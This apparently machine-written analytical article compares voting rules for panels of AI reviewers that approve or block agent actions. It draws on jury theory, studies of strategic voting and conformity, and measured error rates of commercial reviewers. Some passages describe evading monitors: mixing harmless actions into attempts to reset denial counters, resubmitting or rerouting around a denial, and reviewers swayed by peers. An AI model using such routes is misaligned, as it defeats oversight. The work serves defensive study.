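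How much a fourth model adds depends on whether a person handles the cases it escalates. Of the 26 harmful actions that got past all three Claude models, the fixed rules stopped 22 and GPT-5.5 stopped 21. But in eight of those 21 cases, GPT-5.5 sent the action to a person instead of blocking it. If nobody reviews escalated actions and they run anyway, 32 harmful actions get past the Claude models, of which the fixed rules stop 28 and GPT-5.5 stops 13. Counting escalations as failures also raises GPT-5.5's own miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%. Changing how escalations were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

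These results come from invented test cases, most of them written by the team that built the fixed rules, and no attacker was adapting to the reviewers. On a separate set of cloud and infrastructure actions, the fixed rules missed 52.9% of the harmful ones. Yang also tried 558 risky shell scripts from another team. The fixed rules failed to stop 77% of them, and the three Claude models each missed between 60% and 73%. Reviewers that miss about one in ten harmful actions on one set can therefore miss most of them on another.

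Two other studies used panels to assess agents' behaviour but did not compare the three rules. *AURA-Eval* (2026) used judges to assess records of agents' actions. The five-judge panel was right on 76.5% of the cases where one verdict had the most votes, and the three-judge panel chosen for the final scoring was right on 74.7%, a small gap for a sample of 243 records. All five judges agreed on only 86 of those records.

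In *DiscernBench* (2026), three specialist reviewers recommended what an agent should do, and another model turned their recommendations into a decision. Replacing that model with a majority vote generally reduced needless escalations. In one routine case, the model had escalated because one reviewer raised a concern, although the other two recommended going ahead. But the majority vote gave no decision when the three reviewers recommended three different actions. A panel whose members can approve, block or escalate needs a separate rule for such splits, and the safe default for a high-stakes, irreversible action is to escalate.

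## What happens when reviewers adjust their votes to the rule or to each other?

The error rates so far assume *sincere votes*, where each reviewer reports its own finding whatever the rule is. A *strategic vote* is one that a reviewer chooses for its effect on the panel's decision. Strategic voting can make unanimity much less safe than it looks, even when every reviewer wants the panel to decide correctly.

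### Why a doubtful reviewer might approve

Suppose reviewer C finds a possible fault in a proposed action and knows that, under the unanimity rule, A and B must also approve it. If A or B blocks the action, it stops regardless of C's vote. C's vote is *pivotal*, meaning that it decides the outcome, only if A and B both approve, so C can vote as if they had.

But two approvals are evidence that the action is harmless. In the running example, the actions that any one reviewer objects to include 5.5 harmless ones for each harmful one. When the other two reviewers approve, there are 496 harmless ones for each harmful one. So if a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false block, C does better to approve, despite its own finding. For the database deletion, where a false approval is 5,000 times as bad, C should still block.

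A and B can reason the same way, which undermines the argument. If all three approve whatever they find, C learns nothing from A's and B's approvals and should go back to voting on its own finding. In the stable pattern, reviewers always approve actions they find harmless and sometimes approve actions they find harmful. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no reviewer can improve the expected result by changing only its own vote. At a cost ratio of 100, each reviewer approves about 14% of the actions it finds harmful. The last column of the table gives the loss in false blocks.

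| Cost ratio of 100 | False approvals | False blocks | Loss per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, sincere votes | 0.1% | 14.3% | 142 |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 1.1% | 12.4% | 134 |
| Majority, sincere votes | 2.8% | 0.73% | 35 |

Under unanimity, strategic reviewers let through 11 times as many harmful actions as sincere reviewers do. The total loss still falls slightly, because unanimity is too strict for this cost ratio and strategic voting partly compensates. Switching to majority rule reduces the loss far more than strategic voting does.

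### A jury of twelve

The argument became well known through Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), which applied it to criminal juries. Convicting a defendant corresponds to approving an action, because under unanimity a single juror can prevent a conviction just as a single reviewer can block an action. A wrongful conviction is therefore the equivalent of a false approval, and a wrongful acquittal is the equivalent of a false block.

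In their example, half of all defendants are guilty, and each of 12 jurors receives private evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. The jurors want to convict only if they are more than 90% certain of guilt, which amounts to a cost ratio of 9. Let $\sigma$ be the probability that a juror whose evidence points to innocence votes to convict anyway. Each juror then votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability $g = 0.8 + 0.2\sigma$ and an innocent one with probability $i = 0.2 + 0.8\sigma$. In equilibrium, a juror with evidence of innocence must be indifferent between the two votes when the other 11 vote to convict:

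$$\left(\frac{g}{i}\right)^{11}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8} = 9.$$

The first factor measures how much 11 votes to convict raise the odds of guilt, and the second measures how much the juror's own evidence lowers them. Solving for $\sigma$ gives about 0.58, so these jurors vote against their own evidence more than half the time. *Strategic Thinking in Jury Decisions* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2023) restates the general formula, which gives the error rates in the last row below.

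| Votes needed to convict | Wrongful convictions | Wrongful acquittals |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 12 of 12, if jurors voted sincerely | 0.0000004% | 93% |
| 12 of 12, strategic votes | 0.69% | about 65% |

When seven votes are required, jurors have no reason to vote against their own evidence. Requiring all 12 makes both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals more common. Adding jurors under unanimity doesn't help, because each juror then discounts their own doubts more. In this example, the wrongful conviction rate under unanimity rises towards 0.84% as the jury grows, whereas under a fixed share such as 7 in 12 it falls towards zero.

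If a single vote were enough to convict, no juror would vote to convict. A juror with evidence of guilt would change the verdict only if the other 11 had voted to acquit. Even if those 11 votes carried no information, the juror's own evidence makes guilt only 80% likely, which is short of the 90% required. Reviewers in the same position would approve nothing under the any-approver rule, even though it looks like the most permissive rule.

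### The best rule is also the one that keeps votes sincere

Unanimity does badly in this example partly because it doesn't suit how the jurors weigh the two possible errors. Each juror's evidence multiplies or divides the odds of guilt by 4, so requiring seven of 12 votes is best if the jurors consider a wrongful conviction between 1 and 16 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Unanimity would be best only if they considered it more than $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as bad.

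According to *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (2025), Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) were the first to analyse Condorcet's jury as a game, and they showed that sincere voting may not be an equilibrium. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, summarise the other half of the result, that a committee makes full use of its members' information only under the rule for which sincere voting is an equilibrium.

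In the running example, the two conditions match closely. Under majority rule, a reviewer is pivotal when the other two split, so its finding determines whether there are two approvals or one. As calculated earlier, two approvals justify acting at cost ratios up to about 496, and one approval only up to about 2.9. Sincere voting is therefore stable between those two figures, which is exactly the range in which majority is the best rule. Under unanimity it is stable from 496 to about 84,900, and under the any-approver rule from 0.017 to 2.9. These reviewers have no reason to vote strategically if the company has chosen the best rule for its costs.

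Enlarging the panel can undo this. With five reviewers, unanimity is best only at cost ratios above 44,800. At the database deletion's ratio of 5,000, each of five strategic reviewers would approve about 8% of the actions it found harmful, and the false approval rate would rise from 0.001% to 0.016%. Correlated errors also shrink the range of cost ratios at which sincere voting is stable. If three reviewers cast one shared vote 40% of the time, that range under unanimity is only 496 to 2,180. Above 2,180, a reviewer should block even an action it finds harmless, because three approvals are too weak as evidence to justify acting.

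### When a doubt is strong enough

Each juror in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model receives one of only two signals, so no juror can ever be sure of innocence. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) argues that the failure of unanimity is therefore not general. It depends on whether a juror can sometimes receive very strong evidence of innocence, which is the basis for a veto. If so, unanimity can work even in large juries.

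This seems a better description of reviewers that inspect code or commands. Before C adds its own finding, the approvals of A and B imply about 8,900 harmless actions for each harmful one. A vague suspicion only reduces this to 496. But if C has found a specific bug of a kind that is 10,000 times as common in harmful actions as in harmless ones, the figure falls to 0.9, and C should block at any cost ratio above that, however many colleagues approve. The empty date fields in the database example could be evidence of this sort if C has queried the table and found current customers among the records to be deleted. Being able to run that query also gives C less need to guess what its colleagues know.

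In another reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, Coughlan (2000) added two features of real trials to the model. The first is that jurors who disagree produce a mistrial, and possibly a new trial, instead of an acquittal. The second is that jurors can talk before they vote. Coughlan showed that with either feature, sincere voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

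Escalation is the AI panel's counterpart of a mistrial. Suppose any objection sends the action to a person who always decides correctly, and whose time costs a tenth as much as a false block. If A and B approve, C should then object at cost ratios above about 50, compared with 496 if its objection blocked the action outright. Escalating a good action costs less than blocking it, so C has less reason to suppress a doubt. Real people make mistakes and get tired of escalations, which would raise the threshold again.

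Coughlan's point about communication depends on jurors reporting their evidence honestly and weighing each other's reports correctly. Honesty is plausible for reviewers with the same aim, but it is much more doubtful that AI models weigh each other's reports correctly.

### What people do

Laboratory experiments confirm that some people vote strategically, though their behaviour doesn't fully match the theory. Çelebi and Penczynski had juries of three and six guess the colour of an urn. Each juror saw one ball, which matched the urn two-thirds of the time. The jury chose red only if everyone voted red, so a red vote corresponds to an approval. In equilibrium, a juror who sees a blue ball should vote red 32% of the time in a jury of three and 66% of the time in a jury of six.

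The jurors also had to explain their reasoning in writing. Some voted for the colour they saw. Others worked out that a blue vote would spoil the result whenever everyone else had seen red, so they voted red whatever they saw. This reasoning was no more common in the larger jury, although the theory predicts it should be. As a result, larger juries wrongly chose red less often, contrary to the prediction, and wrongly chose blue more often. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment in 2000. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that the larger jury is harder to reason about, so more people vote for the colour they saw.

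These jurors knew how reliable their evidence was, which real jurors and AI reviewers seldom do. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, withheld this information and found that people still voted strategically.

People can also vote differently when their vote is pivotal, even if they infer nothing from the other votes. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, studied 1,960 criminal juries in Louisiana, which then required ten of 12 votes for a verdict. Fewer than 1% of the juries ended with nine votes to convict, one short of the threshold, while 17% ended with exactly ten. This may be partly because some juries kept talking until they had ten votes and then stopped. But Davenport and Winet found a similar effect in laboratory experiments on punishing selfish players. People whose vote could tip the group into punishing were more likely to vote for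 it and came to believe that the target deserved it more. The chance to tip a group into acquitting had no such effect.

The pressure here comes from not wanting to be the person who prevents a decision. Like the pivotal-vote argument, it favours conviction, but it doesn't depend on how bad each kind of error would be, so choosing the right rule wouldn't remove it. It is unknown whether AI models feel anything like this pressure, so it would be unwise to tell a reviewer in its prompt that "only your approval is still missing".

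Unanimity can also make people more honest. Breitmoser and Valasek studied committees whose members have a personal stake in how they vote as well as in what the group decides. Their examples include drug regulators who fear blame for approving a drug that turns out to be harmful. Under majority rule, such a member can avoid blame by voting against approval and count on the others to approve. In the experiment, 20–26% of participants free-rode in this way under majority rule, and they also misreported their evidence to persuade others to cast the vote they were avoiding. When the option they wanted to avoid voting for required unanimity, the estimated share of free-riders was zero, because a single vote against it would block it.

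### Do AI reviewers have a reason to vote strategically?

The pivotal-vote argument applies only to a reviewer that chooses its vote for its effect on the panel's decision, knows the voting rule and knows that others are voting. A company that trains and prompts its own reviewers controls most of these conditions.

A reviewer rewarded for the panel's decision has the same incentives as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors. A reviewer rewarded for its own verdict, without seeing the other votes, has no reason to adjust to the rule or to its colleagues. But the reward can't be based on accuracy alone. In the running example, an action that one reviewer finds harmful is still 5.5 times as likely to be harmless as harmful, so a reviewer that maximised accuracy would approve everything. Its vote is sincere only if the score penalises a false approval between 5.5 and about 940 times as heavily as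 a false block. Within that range, the reviewer reports what it finds under all three rules, and the company can account for how much worse a false approval actually is than a false block when it chooses $k$.

A second disadvantage of group rewards, unrelated to strategy, is that they can reinforce a model's mistakes. In *MarsRL* (2025), one model solves a problem, a second looks for mistakes and a third corrects them. If the second model reports a mistake that doesn't exist but the final answer is still right, a shared reward reinforces the false report. *MarsRL* therefore scores each model's own work against a reference answer. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) found that jointly trained models can also leave the work to a partner, and traced this to the way the training calculates its loss.

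*PROVE* (2026) addresses reviewers that approve a colleague's work without looking at it. If a reviewer has received the complete, unaltered log of the work, its verdict earns +1 if right and −1 if wrong. Otherwise, rejecting earns 0 and approving earns −1, even if the work was fine. A reviewer can therefore gain only by checking, whereas a reward for the group's outcome would score a lucky approval as highly as a careful one.

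Most companies buy their reviewers ready-made and control only the prompt. Describing the consequences of a verdict in the prompt can affect how strict a reviewer is. *Context Over Content* (2026) told AI judges checking for harmful content what their verdict would lead to, such as retraining or decommissioning the model under review. In 58 of 72 comparisons the judges became no stricter, and mostly they became more lenient. There is weaker evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they know others are also checking. In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026), a security scanner blocked 41% of the time alone and 30% of the time in a chain with other checkers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

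### Tests with language models

No published experiment appears to test the pivotal-vote argument on language models directly. That would require giving each model private evidence about an action, changing only the voting rule, and counting how often the models vote against their own evidence.

In the closest study, *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of a model each represented a group, and one of them chose a plan for all three to vote on. In games with conflicting interests, GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 plans under majority rule, each at one group's expense. Under unanimity it passed two of 24, and both benefited everyone. In later games with a Qwen model, all under unanimity, the representatives approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the representative of the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. The models used their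 veto when they had a reason to, but each representative knew exactly what its group would gain or lose, so it had nothing to learn from the other votes. Reviewers of a risky command, by contrast, don't know whether it is harmful.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. Its benchmark tests whether a model can find a ballot that gets it a better election result, but the model is given all the other ballots. The paper reports no results for any model yet.

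Some indirect evidence suggests that models may miss the inference. In an auction for something worth the same unknown amount to every bidder, the winner is usually the one who overestimated that amount most. A sensible bidder allows for this by asking what winning would imply, just as a pivotal voter asks what being pivotal would imply. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that GPT-4o didn't make this allowance and lost money on average when it won. This is weak evidence about reviewers, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and, according to Çelebi and Penczynski, people find the inference much easier in voting than in auctions.

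The wording of the prompt may affect reviewers' votes more than the rule itself. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a choice whose outcome depended on how many others chose the same option. The models chose that option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% of the time under another, logically equivalent one. A company that explains its voting rule to the reviewers could therefore change their votes in ways that no equilibrium calculation would predict. Leaving the rule out of the prompt avoids this problem, and reviewers don't need to know the rule to vote sincerely.

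### Reviewers that see each other's votes

There is far more evidence that models adjust their votes to one another than to the voting rule. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu asked six small open models whether content was safe, then asked again after showing them messages from six simulated peers. Alone, the average reviewer wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items. This rose to 56.5% when the peers abstained, so being asked again with peers present was enough to make reviewers flag more harmless items. When the peers all wrongly called the items unsafe, it rose to 87.5%. After seeing the peers' wrong answer, all six reviewers flagged the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?", which they had all first called safe.

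The majority vote did not correct this. It flagged 100% of the harmless items, almost exactly the rate that independent votes at those individual error rates would produce. The harm came from the message making each reviewer less accurate, so a company that measured only the correlation between reviewers would have missed it.

Reviewers gave in to about 75% of pushes towards "unsafe" but only 17% of pushes towards "safe", and the panel's rate of missed harmful content rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. That is reassuring for a panel that guards against harm, but it may not carry over to other tasks. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), AI judges of computer programs saw randomly generated verdicts, each with an 82% chance of being "correct". When the judges changed their minds, 89.5% of the changes were towards the random majority. Most actions an agent proposes are harmless, so reviewers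 who can see earlier votes will usually see approvals. If they follow the majority as these judges did, the rare objections are the votes most likely to change.

Correct objections are no more likely to survive than mistaken ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied AI judges that deliberated after hearing a debate. In panels of three similar judges, about a quarter of those in the minority switched sides, far more than in the majority. Minority judges switched more often when they were right than when they were wrong. More diverse panels did better.

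Some stronger models are vulnerable too. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models problems along with a wrong answer that simulated auditors endorsed. When two auditors agreed on the wrong answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one set of tasks and from 100% to 23% on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost none. In some failures, the model reached the right answer in its written reasoning but gave the auditors' answer in its final response. A company could look for this mismatch in its reviewers' records. Swapping the order of the same two auditors raised accuracy from 37% to 61% in one case, so the first vote a reviewer sees may influence it more than later ones.

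Models can also change their votes too rarely. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), juries of 12 AI jurors with assigned personalities were meant to discuss a murder case until they agreed, but 17 of 18 runs ended without a verdict. GPT-4o jurors hardly ever changed their votes, even when the prompt hadn't assigned them a vote. The study had only three runs per condition, so it mainly shows that conformity depends on the model and the set-up, and that a company has to measure it in its own panel.

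### Voting or debating

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared ways of ending a debate between three copies of a small Llama 3 model. With the consensus methods, the agents talked until enough of them agreed. With the voting methods, they discussed for three rounds and then voted. Voting did better on reasoning tasks, by 13.2% on average, and consensus did better on knowledge questions, by 2.8%.

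Voting's lead over consensus varied widely around the average for reasoning. It was 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 0.2 points on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The agents also talked for longer under voting, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 under consensus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule.

The required level of agreement made little difference. On five of the six tasks, unanimous and majority consensus scored within about one point of each other, and on the sixth majority was 2.3 points ahead. Agents that agree after one or two rounds will usually meet either requirement. A unanimity rule protects against harm because each reviewer can object, so it protects much less if the discussion has already removed the objections. However, stricter consensus did better on reading questions that had no answer in the text, and declining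 to answer is more like blocking an action than picking an answer is.

More discussion before a vote slightly reduced accuracy, in line with the SLMJury finding that debate made judges worse. Accuracy rose by up to 3.3% when every agent wrote its own answer before seeing the others'.

### Secret, simultaneous votes

Visible votes can weaken a panel even if its reviewers are perfectly rational. Suppose the three reviewers in the running example vote in turn and can see earlier votes. Each is rewarded for its own verdict, and a false approval is penalised 100 times as heavily as a false block, so a reviewer should approve only when there are more than 100 harmless actions for each harmful one. The first reviewer votes sincerely. So does the second, because an approval followed by an objection leaves only 52 harmless actions for each harmful one. But once two reviewers have approved, the third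 should approve even if it finds a problem, because there are still 496 harmless actions for each harmful one. Its vote then adds no information, so under unanimity the panel lets through 1% of harmful actions, as a panel of two would, instead of 0.1%.

Even when votes are hidden, a reviewer can sometimes infer them from the procedure. A panel that requires unanimous approval and stops at the first block consults its third reviewer only if the first two approved, so a third reviewer that knows the procedure can tell how they voted. Under majority rule, a third reviewer that votes only to break ties knows that the first two disagreed. The second pass in Claude Code's auto mode runs only after the first has flagged an action, so a model that knew the design would know the first verdict. Under unanimity, stopping early saves only about 5% of the reviews, which is too little to justify this risk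 for a high-stakes action.

Voting at the same time, in separate sessions, closes both routes. Each reviewer should see the proposed action and the relevant data, but not any votes, a running tally or another reviewer's summary. Davenport and Winet also recommend hiding votes in human groups and making votes harder to change once cast.

Secrecy does have a drawback when reviewers know different things. If only C has looked at the table, A and B won't know about the empty date fields unless C tells them. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) studies groups in this position, where most agents can't find the answer alone. Each agent gives a private answer and a public one, and separately chooses a document to share. The paper reports that discussion helps less when agents keep their disagreement to themselves. A panel could adapt this setup by recording a secret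 vote, letting reviewers share evidence but not verdicts, and then holding a second secret vote. C would share the query that lists current customers with empty date fields, and A and B could run it. If C then withdrew its objection without new evidence about those customers, the first vote would still be on record, and the company could treat the change as a reason to escalate.

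## How often does each rule stop harmless actions?

Of the 990 harmless actions in the running example, a panel of three reviewers stops about 141 under the unanimity rule, about 7 under the majority rule and almost none under the any-approver rule. Of the 10 harmful actions, the panel lets through an average of 0.01, 0.28 and 2.7 respectively. These counts assume that reviewers vote sincerely and independently.

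| Per 1,000 actions | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions stopped | Inaction rate | Share of blocks that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 49.5 | 9.0 | 5.9% | 85% |
| Unanimity rule | 141.2 | 9.99 | 15.1% | 93% |
| Majority rule | 7.2 | 9.72 | 1.7% | 42% |
| Any-approver rule | 0.12 | 7.29 | 0.7% | 2% |

Unanimity blocks about 14 harmless actions for each harmful one. The share of blocks that are false alarms grows as harm becomes rarer. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, 99% of unanimity's blocks and 88% of the majority rule's are false alarms, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before. Shared mistakes narrow the gap between the rules. If the reviewers cast one shared vote 40% of the time, unanimity stops about 105 harmless actions, the majority rule 24 and the any-approver rule 20.

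### The three rules on real access requests

In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three open models judged 1,215 requests for access to files and records. The written policy permitted 767 of them and forbade 448. The paper scores panels only under the unanimity rule, but it gives counts for every reviewer, pair and trio, so results for the majority and any-approver rules can be calculated.

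| | Permitted requests stopped, of 767 | Forbidden requests approved, of 448 |
|---|---|---|
| Best reviewer alone | 10 (1.3%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Unanimity rule | 265 (34.6%) | 0 |
| Majority rule | 34 (4.4%) | 12 (2.7%) |
| Any-approver rule | 1 (0.1%) | 262 (58.5%) |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B was the best reviewer. Giving a second model a veto prevented Qwen's one wrong approval but stopped 171 more permitted requests. Giving a third model a veto stopped another 84 and prevented no further wrong approvals. Under unanimity, independent reviewers with the same individual error rates would have stopped 271 permitted requests, so the overlap between these models' mistakes barely reduced the number stopped.

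How many harmless actions a veto stops depends on which model has it. The weakest of the three models, used alone, approved 261 forbidden requests. Adding Qwen3.5-27B with a veto blocked 260 of those and only eight additional permitted requests.

### Larger panels stall more often

In the running example, unanimity stops 14% of harmless actions with three reviewers, 23% with five and 37% with nine. A panel of nine would match a single reviewer's 5% only if each member blocked no more than about 0.6% of harmless actions.

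Sasahara and colleagues, whose panel of 20 accurate advisers split in most cases, speak of "visible dissent" when at least two advisers take each side. If $K$ independent advisers (at least four) are each right with probability $p$, and $q = 1-p$, its probability is

$$P_{\text{vis}} = 1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p).$$

The two subtracted terms cover the cases in which all advisers agree or only one disagrees with the rest. Both terms approach zero as the panel grows, so a split becomes almost certain unless accuracy is 100%. The next table applies the formula to harmless actions in the running example.

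| Reviewers | At least one objects | At least two on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | impossible |
| 9 | 37% | 7% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 96% |

A majority of 20 or more such reviewers would almost never stop a harmless action. The middle column applies to unanimity, because one objection is enough to stop an action. Under this rule, a panel of 100 would approve about six harmless actions in 1,000.

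Sasahara and colleagues prove that when advisers are less than 80% accurate, adding more of them eventually makes dissent more common than a correct majority. At 70% accuracy, this first happens with 14 advisers, who disagree 95% of the time and reach the correct majority 94% of the time.

They also suggest using the formula to check a panel. Shared mistakes usually make splits rarer. In a simulation of those 14 advisers with strongly correlated errors, the split rate fell from 95% to 63%. A large unanimous panel that seldom stalls may therefore have very good reviewers or reviewers that repeat each other's mistakes. Easy cases can also make splits rare, so a company would have to account for difficulty before drawing a conclusion.

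### False blocks over a whole task

Agents usually need several actions to do useful work. Suppose a task takes 20 harmless actions and a panel of three reviewers checks each one. The chance that the panel blocks none of them is its approval rate for harmless actions, raised to the 20th power.

| | 20 harmless steps, no false block | Steps before a false block becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
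| One reviewer | 36% | 14 |
| Unanimity rule | 4.6% | 5 |
| Majority rule | 86% | 96 |
| Any-approver rule | 99.8% | about 5,500 |

An average task would have nearly three false blocks under unanimity. The calculation treats the steps as independent, so it probably overestimates how many tasks are affected. A reviewer that misunderstands a task's purpose may object to many of its steps, so the same number of false blocks would affect fewer tasks but badly disrupt each one.

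### Ties, missing votes and timeouts

A panel with an even number of reviewers needs a rule for ties. With four reviewers from the running example, blocking on a tie stops about 1.4% of harmless actions (14 of the 990) and lets through 0.4% of harmful ones. Approving on a tie stops about 0.05% of harmless actions and lets through 5.2% of harmful ones. Tossing a coin gives exactly the same error rates as a three-member majority, so the fourth reviewer adds no accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues show that any even-sized panel of equally accurate advisers that breaks ties by coin toss is only as accurate as a panel with one fewer member.

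Missing votes increase the number of harmless actions stopped most under unanimity. If each reviewer fails to return a readable vote 2% of the time, and the panel counts that as a rejection, unanimity stops 191 harmless actions instead of 141, and the majority rule stops 13 or 14 instead of 7. If one of the three reviewers goes offline, unanimity stops all 990. The majority rule stops about 97, because both remaining reviewers must approve, and the any-approver rule stops two or three.

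A failure rate of 2% may be too low for a reviewer that has to fill in a long form. When Jing and colleagues asked for the policy requirements, findings and evidence along with the decision, Qwen3.5-27B gave no usable decision on 48 to 50 of 160 test cases, and a smaller Qwen model on 117 to 124. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every decision readable. With the larger model, 74 or 75 of the 80 permitted operations then went ahead, compared with 45 to 51 before.

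Formatting failures can also look like good judgment. In one run, the smaller model stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but it stopped 58 of them only because its replies were unreadable. A company that counted every stop as a real objection would have given that reviewer a perfect score for preventing harm.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second agent reviews requests to act outside a restricted area called a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists one small model as the code editor's usual reviewer and another as its fallback. A fallback avoids the extra blocks caused by timeouts, but the panel's error rates then depend on the fallback's.

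### Trying again after a block

A blocked agent can usually submit a different action. If it resubmits the same action and the reviewers judge it afresh each time, the action needs to pass only once, so resubmitting works like an any-approver rule across rounds.

| | Harmless actions stopped, one try | Harmless actions stopped, three tries | Harmful actions approved, one try | Harmful actions approved, three tries |
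|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Majority rule | 0.73% | almost 0% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| Any-approver rule | 0.0125% | almost 0% | 27.1% | 61.3% |

Unanimity does very well here, with both error rates at 0.3% after three tries. But the table's figures hold only if a reviewer's second verdict is independent of its first. A reviewer that misread the empty date fields once will probably misread them again, so resubmitting the action unchanged would probably achieve little.

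Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes "flapping" in Cursor's tests of its reviewer, where the reviewer allows the same case on some runs and blocks it on others. If it allows a harmful action six times out of ten, the action has a 94% chance of getting through at least once in three tries. Gomes and McPeak treat flapping as a sign that the instructions are unclear and tighten them.

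Resubmission is most useful when the agent changes the action itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. The reviewer examined 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The inaction rate includes all seven, so it can overstate how much work is lost.

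When an agent changes course after a denial, it can be hard to tell whether its new action is safer or just another way of doing what was refused. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and stops the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

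Any approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent could keep the count low by mixing harmless actions in with its attempts at a harmful one. If the reviewers judged each attempt afresh, at least one of ten harmful attempts would be approved 1% of the time under unanimity, 25% under majority and 96% under the any-approver rule.

Limits like these also stop well-behaved agents when false blocks are common. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. With the running example's reviewers, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 denials after about 140 reviewed actions under unanimity, compared with about 2,760 under majority.

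### What developers have measured

Most reviewers in use in 2026 are single models, so their published figures show how individual members of a panel might perform. The figures also measure different things. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff and false approvals on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions it reviewed, and they measured false approvals on invented cases of overreach. Cursor's figure of about 4% is the share of reviewed actions that its reviewer blocks, rightly or wrongly.

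| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code, both passes | 0.4% | 17% |
| Codex | at most about 0.9% | 9.7% |
| Cursor | at most about 4% | not published |

In the two Claude Code rows, the any-approver rule lets the second pass clear about 95% of the first pass's false alarms. The second pass also clears some actions that the first pass had rightly flagged, which raises false approvals from 6.6% to 17%.

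With both of Claude Code's passes in place, all three products block a smaller share of harmless actions than the 5% assumed in the running example. If three independent reviewers each blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, as Claude Code does, the unanimity rule would block 1.2% of them, and a task of 20 harmless steps would have a 79% chance of finishing without a false block.

False blocks can be more common when tasks are ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks whose goal was clear but whose permitted scope or risk was not. Claude Code's check reviewed 160 actions, blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones and approving 70.3% of the harmful ones. Three independent reviewers with that false block rate would stop 68% of harmless actions under unanimity. A company that wants to know how many harmless actions unanimity will stop therefore has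 to measure false blocks on its own agent's work, including ambiguous tasks.

The reviewers' settings matter as much as the rule that combines their verdicts. One guard described in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions by default and 18 of them in its strictest configuration. Fifty actions are too few to establish a rate of zero, since a guard that blocks 5% of legitimate actions on average would still have about an 8% chance of blocking none of the 50.

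Clearer instructions can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, which changing $k$ cannot do. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 23 models on invented agent actions, first with plain rules and then with examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. With the examples, all 23 caught more violations and 21 raised fewer false alarms. One model interrupted 4.8% of clean actions, down from 30.6%, and caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%. Under unanimity, three independent reviewers with that model's error rates would stop 67% of clean actions with the plain rules and 14% with the examples.

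### What users do about frequent interruptions

Most of the evidence on how users react concerns requests for permission rather than blocks by AI reviewers, but both interrupt work. Many people respond to these requests by switching the protection off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", and such commands can do almost anything a program can do.

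*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people. Thirteen used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts, and three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who similarly found that GPT-5.6's unexpected file deletions happened mostly when users had turned off both the sandbox and the automatic review.

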